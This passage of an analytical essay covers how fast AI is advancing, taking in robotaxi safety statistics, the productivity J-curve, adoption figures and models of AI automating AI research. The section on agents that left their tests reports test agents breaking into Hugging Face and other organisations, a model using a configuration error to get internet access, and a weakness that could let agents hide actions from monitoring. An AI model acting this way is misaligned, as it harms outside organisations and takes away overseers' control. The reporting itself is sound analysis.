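Prospect attributes the delay in driverless cars to the large number of unusual situations that arise on the road. In October 2023, for example, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

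Rare accidents also make safety slow to prove. If cars cause *r* deaths per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in *m* miles is

*P* = *e*^(−*rm*).

In 2013, American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Strictly, a major change to the software would restart the count.

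AI Futures objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It concludes that the delay came from today's AI learning inefficiently, and that better AI will not have this problem. That may be true of the learning, but even a perfect driver would need to drive 275 million miles to prove its safety by this method. Faster learning would therefore shorten only part of the delay unless regulators accepted other evidence.

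Commercial robotaxi service is now growing quickly. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas with Waymo service by 1 September 2026, including three where it began that day. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that the company expanded its coverage by that amount within a week in late October.

Waymo's driverless service is still small compared with all driving. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, the company's busiest month there. That is about 51,000 rides a day, or one for every 770 residents. Nearly half of the miles carried no passenger. Waymo's cars could drive without a person well enough for the company to sell rides, but it then had to work on the cost of moving empty cars.

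### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better, because firms spend time and money learning to use it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) argue that much of this spending is investment that statisticians do not count. Statisticians can record a firm's purchase of a computer, but they cannot easily measure what the firm invests in redesigning its procedures, reorganising its data or training its staff.

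Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce £100,000 a year. For two years it moves ten of them from their usual jobs to redesigning the work around AI. When they return in the third year, everyone produces 15 per cent more than before.

| Year | Sales | Uncounted investment | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10.0m | – | £100,000 | £100,000 |
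| 1 | £9.0m | £1.0m | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| 2 | £9.0m | £1.0m | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| 3 | £11.5m | – | £115,000 | £115,000 |

Official productivity falls by 10 per cent in the first year, although everyone is working as productively as before. In the third year it appears to rise by 28 per cent, but the true increase is 15 per cent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

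Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once they included uncounted investment connected with computer hardware and software. They inferred the size of that investment partly from firms' stock market values, so the estimate depends on how accurately investors valued those firms.

The J-curve gives David's explanation of Solow's paradox a mechanism that economists can measure, but it can also be used to excuse any disappointing result. If the redesign in the example fails and sales only return to £10 million, the firm has wasted £2 million, but its figures for the first two years would be the same as if the redesign had succeeded. Low productivity during the early spread of AI is therefore compatible with either a coming boom or a great deal of wasted effort.

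### More code than software

Software is a good place to look for AI's early effects because programmers adopted it quickly and leave detailed records of their work. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

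A technical imbalance could produce this pattern. Suppose a release takes twenty weeks, with seven spent writing code and thirteen spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180 per cent), the seven weeks shrink to two and a half. The release then takes fifteen and a half weeks, so the team can make 29 per cent more releases a year. The time split is invented, but the example shows that releases can increase by much less than coding speed even when the extra code is useful.

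Another possible explanation is that AI writes more code than a person would for the same result, which would raise activity without bringing a release closer. Releases may also have become larger, so counting them would miss some of the gain. The download figures give some reason to doubt this, but users have limited time for new software, however good it is.

Firms are adopting AI gradually. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share keeps gaining half a point a month, it will reach 50 per cent in a little under five years. If it keeps growing by the same percentage every eight months, it will reach 50 per cent in a little under three years.

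Either pace would be faster than electrification. At half a percentage point a month, AI use would spread from 25 to 75 per cent of firms in about eight years, while American factories took two decades to do the same with electric power. But starting to use a chatbot is much easier than installing a motor, and the Census figure does not show how much of a firm's work involves AI.

By the spring of 2026, the broadest economic figures showed little sign of AI. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. Thompson agreed with them that AI's effect on jobs was slow, but not about its dangers.

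### Hundreds of millions of users

The figures for consumers are very different. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, reached about 100 million users in two months. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used it every week, a company count that no outsider has audited.

Revenue has also grown very fast. The usual measure is *annualised revenue*, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI reported $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. None of these figures is audited, and the two from 2026 are not official company statements.

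AI Futures regards what people will pay for AI as the simplest measure of how much it matters to them. By that measure, AI is spreading very fast, but if both 2026 reports are right, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 per cent of world output. Sichel made a similar point about computers in the 1990s, when very rapid growth in a small part of the economy barely affected the total. Revenue may understate the value of AI, since many people use it free, but it is also a cost to the firms that buy AI.

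Access explains much of the difference between consumers and firms in AI adoption. Someone who wanted to use the internet in the 1990s had to buy an expensive computer and put up with a slow connection, and often learned the basics at work first. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot on the day it is released. Trying it takes a minute, and people can ignore the answer if it is wrong. A firm that wants to rely on a chatbot must decide who checks the results, what data it may access, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

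The number of users is also a poor measure of how people use the product. According to Altman's figures, quoted by O'Reilly, less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7 per cent of paying users chose reasoning models on a given day for nearly a year after OpenAI introduced them. Narayanan uses this as evidence that habits change slowly.

Later events support him less well. GPT-5, released in August 2025, chose automatically when to reason, and Altman said within days that daily use of reasoning had risen to 7 per cent of free users and 24 per cent of paying ones. Most people did not have to learn anything. The obstacle was at least partly the product's design, which one company could change overnight. The layout of a business and rules about medical responsibility will be harder to change, so such sudden adoption is more likely among consumers than in hospitals.

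### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing *agents*, AI systems that can take many actions on their own, when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests its staff had set up incorrectly. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

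Developers found these problems only by running the systems, as happened with the Comet's metal fatigue. Unlike in Rosenberg's cases of learning by using, the faults appeared in the developers' own tests and still affected outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan had written in their newsletter that the risks of AI arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The break-in at Hugging Face is a clear exception, since slow adoption by customers could not have prevented it. But Narayanan had also told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and should not base safety on escape being difficult.

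OpenAI responded with a series of delays:

| Activity | Delay |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced in August |
| Its largest planned training run of that kind | Still on hold on 19 August |
| Training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

The third delay came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet in September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports how long the delay lasted. OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, by letting only a small group of testers use its full computer security abilities.

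The training pauses were short compared with the delays in earlier technologies. They lasted two weeks and 11 days, or 25 days in total, while De Havilland needed more than four years to put a redesigned Comet into service. Some progress continued during the pauses, but even if all of it had stopped, Epoch's index would have ended up only about one point lower, given its recent rate of growth.

OpenAI could repair its systems quickly partly because it used AI to find the faults. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. If AI can find and fix such problems faster than people can, delays like those Rosenberg described may become shorter.

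It is less clear how complete the repairs were. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new, stricter security also caused significant expense and delay in research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. These continuing precautions could slow progress slightly for years, which would be harder to see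 in the data than a two-week pause.

The incidents affected release more than training. Reuters, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Training resumed on 1 October, so OpenAI could keep improving its models before releasing them. Public models may therefore understate what the best systems can do, and a later release could look like a jump even if progress inside the company had been steady.

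## 2025–2026: AI that does AI research, and why forecasts differ

In Rosenberg's case studies, people had to solve the problems that a new technology created. They had to bore a better cylinder for Watt's engine and find the cracks in the Comet's cabin. AI systems have begun to do such work on AI. For example, OpenAI's agents looked for flaws in their own restricted environments. This is the main reason to think the history of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI.

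AI differs from earlier technologies partly in degree. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design new chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). They ask whether AI's feedback is strong enough to keep speeding up progress even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

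### When research speeds itself up

Their analysis builds on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that when *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach a given level of capability. In a simplified version of the model,

yearly improvement in *A* = *c* × *R* × *A*^*φ*,

where *R* is the amount of research, *c* is a constant, and *φ* measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If *φ* is 1, a fixed amount of research improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If *φ* is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and progress slows unless the amount of research grows, as it did for computer chips.

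If AI does some of the research, better algorithms also increase *R*. When *R* grows in proportion to *A*^*k*, the yearly improvement is proportional to *A*^(*φ*+*k*), and progress speeds up only if *φ* + *k* is greater than 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of *A* takes if the first takes twelve.

| Doubling | *φ* + *k* = 0.8 | *φ* + *k* = 1 | *φ* + *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
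| 2nd | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 5th | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 41.8 | 12 | 3.4 |

At 0.8, progress is faster than it would be without feedback, but it still slows over time. At 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If that continued, algorithms would become infinitely efficient in less than eight years. That is impossible, so some limit must break the pattern first, as happened with ships, which one curve predicted would become infinitely large in 1869.

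Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that runaway growth of this kind is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If developers could never train and test a new model in less than a month, models could still improve by a larger factor each time, so progress could be faster than exponential, but it would not become infinite on any date.

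### The fivefold limit

Feedback can also fade because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. If AI makes 80 per cent of the work instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the project still takes 20 days, so research is five times as fast. More generally, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

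| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is ten times as fast at 80 per cent of the work, making it even faster speeds up research only a little, while extending it to more of the work can help much more. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do today may therefore expect very different rates of progress, because one thinks people will keep doing the last 20 per cent and the other thinks AI will soon do most of it.

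Even a fivefold speed-up would fit a year's research into about ten weeks. But AI capability would not improve five times as fast, because much of its growth comes from using more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while the computing power used to train models grows four- to fivefold. If algorithms improved five times as fast and computing power kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the combined growth rate would be about 2.7 times today's.

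### What the remaining part might be

At Anthropic, Claude writes code so quickly that human review has already become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This is another technical imbalance, but AI may be able to relieve it by reviewing code too.

Computing power will be harder to replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of models. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. They might use the chips more efficiently by designing smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and writing better code. But some of these gains are limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. There is also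 evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large models, in which case small experiments could miss them.

Nobody knows how many experiments better thinking can replace. Economists have tried to estimate this from how companies responded to changes in the prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive. Companies can also buy more chips to run more experiments, and successful AI would help pay for them. But adding chips takes longer than writing software, and people outside the industry can block the data centres that house them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

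The last part is judgement, such as knowing which questions are worth studying and when a result is wrong. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with human researchers' decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. If that result holds up outside the company, AI will soon be capable of this kind of judgement too.

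A test by outsiders was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, which is the part of research that is easy to check, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, and companies have released stronger models since.

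### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the work had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

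Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is probably too large to be only a rating error, but no outsider can check the exact figure.

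The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If that 26 per cent had become instantaneous and nothing else had changed, research would be only 35 per cent faster. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still supervise the work it leads. The speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's internal capability index is more direct evidence, but it does not show that automated research was the cause.

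OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

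These claims are believable partly because AI has improved quickly on public tests of research skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than deciding what to investigate, because the expected result is already known.

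### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI research can already sustain its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is taken to be 1. Capability is measured on Epoch's index, which rises by about 6.5 points when computing power or algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research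 productivity by more than 15 per cent.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point.

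The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list another study, which estimates that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent per point, below the estimate of 9 per cent. Their conclusion that AI research does not yet sustain its own acceleration is reasonable, but it depends on which study of algorithms is right.

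Feedback below the threshold could still more than double the rate of algorithmic progress without causing an explosion. At 9 per cent per point, the strength of the loop is about 0.56, so a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms from outside the loop leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.31 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. This speed-up would look like a change in growth rate.

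The strength of the loop may also be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the easiest discoveries may run out, or AI may speed up only the parts of research where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues call the result of the second possibility a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost £50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from £100 million to £50.5 million, and can then barely fall further until someone improves the other process.

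*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if AI could do all of the research on software. The model includes the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and does only 5 per cent of the work in other kinds of research. This is compatible with the estimate above, which Basil Halperin also worked on, because that estimate measures how strong the loop is now, not how strong it would be after full automation. But Ord's objection applies to the simulation if the time to complete each loop cannot keep shrinking.

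### The September 2026 warning

On 28 September 2026, a group of 22 researchers warned that automating AI research could cause an *intelligence explosion*, in which years of progress take months or less. The group included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

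Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of the paper. Their main argument is that because AI systems can be copied, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would then help build better successors. A Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, says the group thinks that within two years AI could do most research projects that now take people months.

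The number of automated researchers matters much less if they can do only part of the work. In the earlier example, even an unlimited number of them would make research only five times as fast. The argument therefore depends on full automation. The group accepts that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, but says preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome them. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate gives some support to the idea that this could happen later, but not that it has begun.

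The group's policy advice depends less on the forecast. The group wants governments to place auditors inside AI companies and require reports on how much research AI does, how fast capability is growing and how companies divide their spending. These measures would show whether progress was gradual or abrupt, so they would be useful in either case.

### Forecasts twenty years apart

The best-known forecasts of fast progress come from AI Futures. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. The group's more recent forecasts give later dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. At about the same time, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of *superforecasters*,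 people with unusually good records of prediction. The institute's results look completely different from AI Futures' forecasts, but it also asked very different questions.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program | Median mid-2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
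| Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the experts give AGI only about a 40 per cent chance by then.

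Different assumptions about the current trend explain little of the gap between forecasts. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours in April 2026. A month's work is about 167 hours, which is 5.4 doublings away. AI will reach that horizon in early 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumes, or in mid-2029 if it returns to doubling every seven months. These dates are only sixteen months apart, while the forecasts differ by about two decades.

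Definitions explain more of the difference between the forecasts. An AI system could replace every programmer at OpenAI and still be worse than a good lawyer, manager or therapist. Much of the work in those jobs has no answer that a computer can check, and METR found in November that AI still does worse on such tasks. If skill at programming does not lead to these other skills, both median forecasts could be right.

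AI Futures expects automated programming to speed up the research needed for AI to learn the other skills, so AGI would follow fairly soon. Anyone who expects a twenty-year gap has to think that the remaining parts of research will limit the speed-up, that skills will not transfer, or that AI's progress in programming will stall. This seems to be the most important disagreement, and today's programming tests cannot settle it.

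Adoption affects the two forecasts differently. The feedback AI Futures describes takes place inside a few companies, so Kokotajlo's date depends little on whether hospitals and law firms use AI. The institute's question is also about ability, but most of the panel has to agree that AGI exists, and panelists may need to see AI doing these jobs before they agree. The panel's median combines many separate judgements, which makes its assumptions harder to examine than those of a published model.

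Both groups have weaknesses as forecasters. AI Futures' central dates have moved by more than a year within a few months. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. Clark sees unpublished research at Anthropic, but the company benefits if investors expect rapid progress. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he calls his conclusion "a reluctant view" because its implications are so large.

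Experts and superforecasters were closer together on the narrower question of acceleration. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of *effective compute*, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. Both groups made these estimates before Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures on automated research, so a new survey might give different results.

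### The case against relying on long trends

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about AI's future often disagree mainly about history and philosophy. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. Each position depends on answers to three questions that science cannot settle:

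- Can a machine be intelligent, and could people recognise it if it were?
- How far into the past and future can one extend a trend?
- Will technological progress accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

Forecasters who expect progress to accelerate and those who expect it to level off have both misread long trends. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil makes a similar argument today. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off, but claims that successive technologies keep the overall trend exponential. His critic Theodore Modis thinks the overall trend will level off too. In 2005 Modis used an S-curve to predict that internet use would stop growing at about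 72 per cent of people. In the United States it has reached about 92 per cent and is still growing.

An S-curve and an exponential look almost the same early on, so past data may not show which one a technology is following. Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who calls transformative AI inevitable carries a heavy burden of proof, because the claim holds only if all three answers support it. That is a fair objection to certainty, but someone who thinks transformative AI is 60 per cent likely does not have to prove any of the three, and sceptics also rely on unproven answers.

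Fisher and Severini also warn that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about, because companies and governments that expect it will race to build it first. Similarly, if investors believe that research will soon be automated, they will pay for more chips, making a shortage of computing power less likely to prevent that automation.

Their third question is becoming easier to test than they suggest. They describe three possible futures, in which obstacles grow faster than innovations, at the same rate, or more slowly. These correspond to *φ* + *k* being below, equal to, or above 1, and Cunningham and colleagues have shown roughly how to estimate this sum. The main gaps in the data are how fast algorithms are improving inside AI companies, how research spending is split between staff and computing, and how many technical advances AI produces. The companies already have much of this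 information, and publishing it would help forecasters more than additional historical data on coal or ships.
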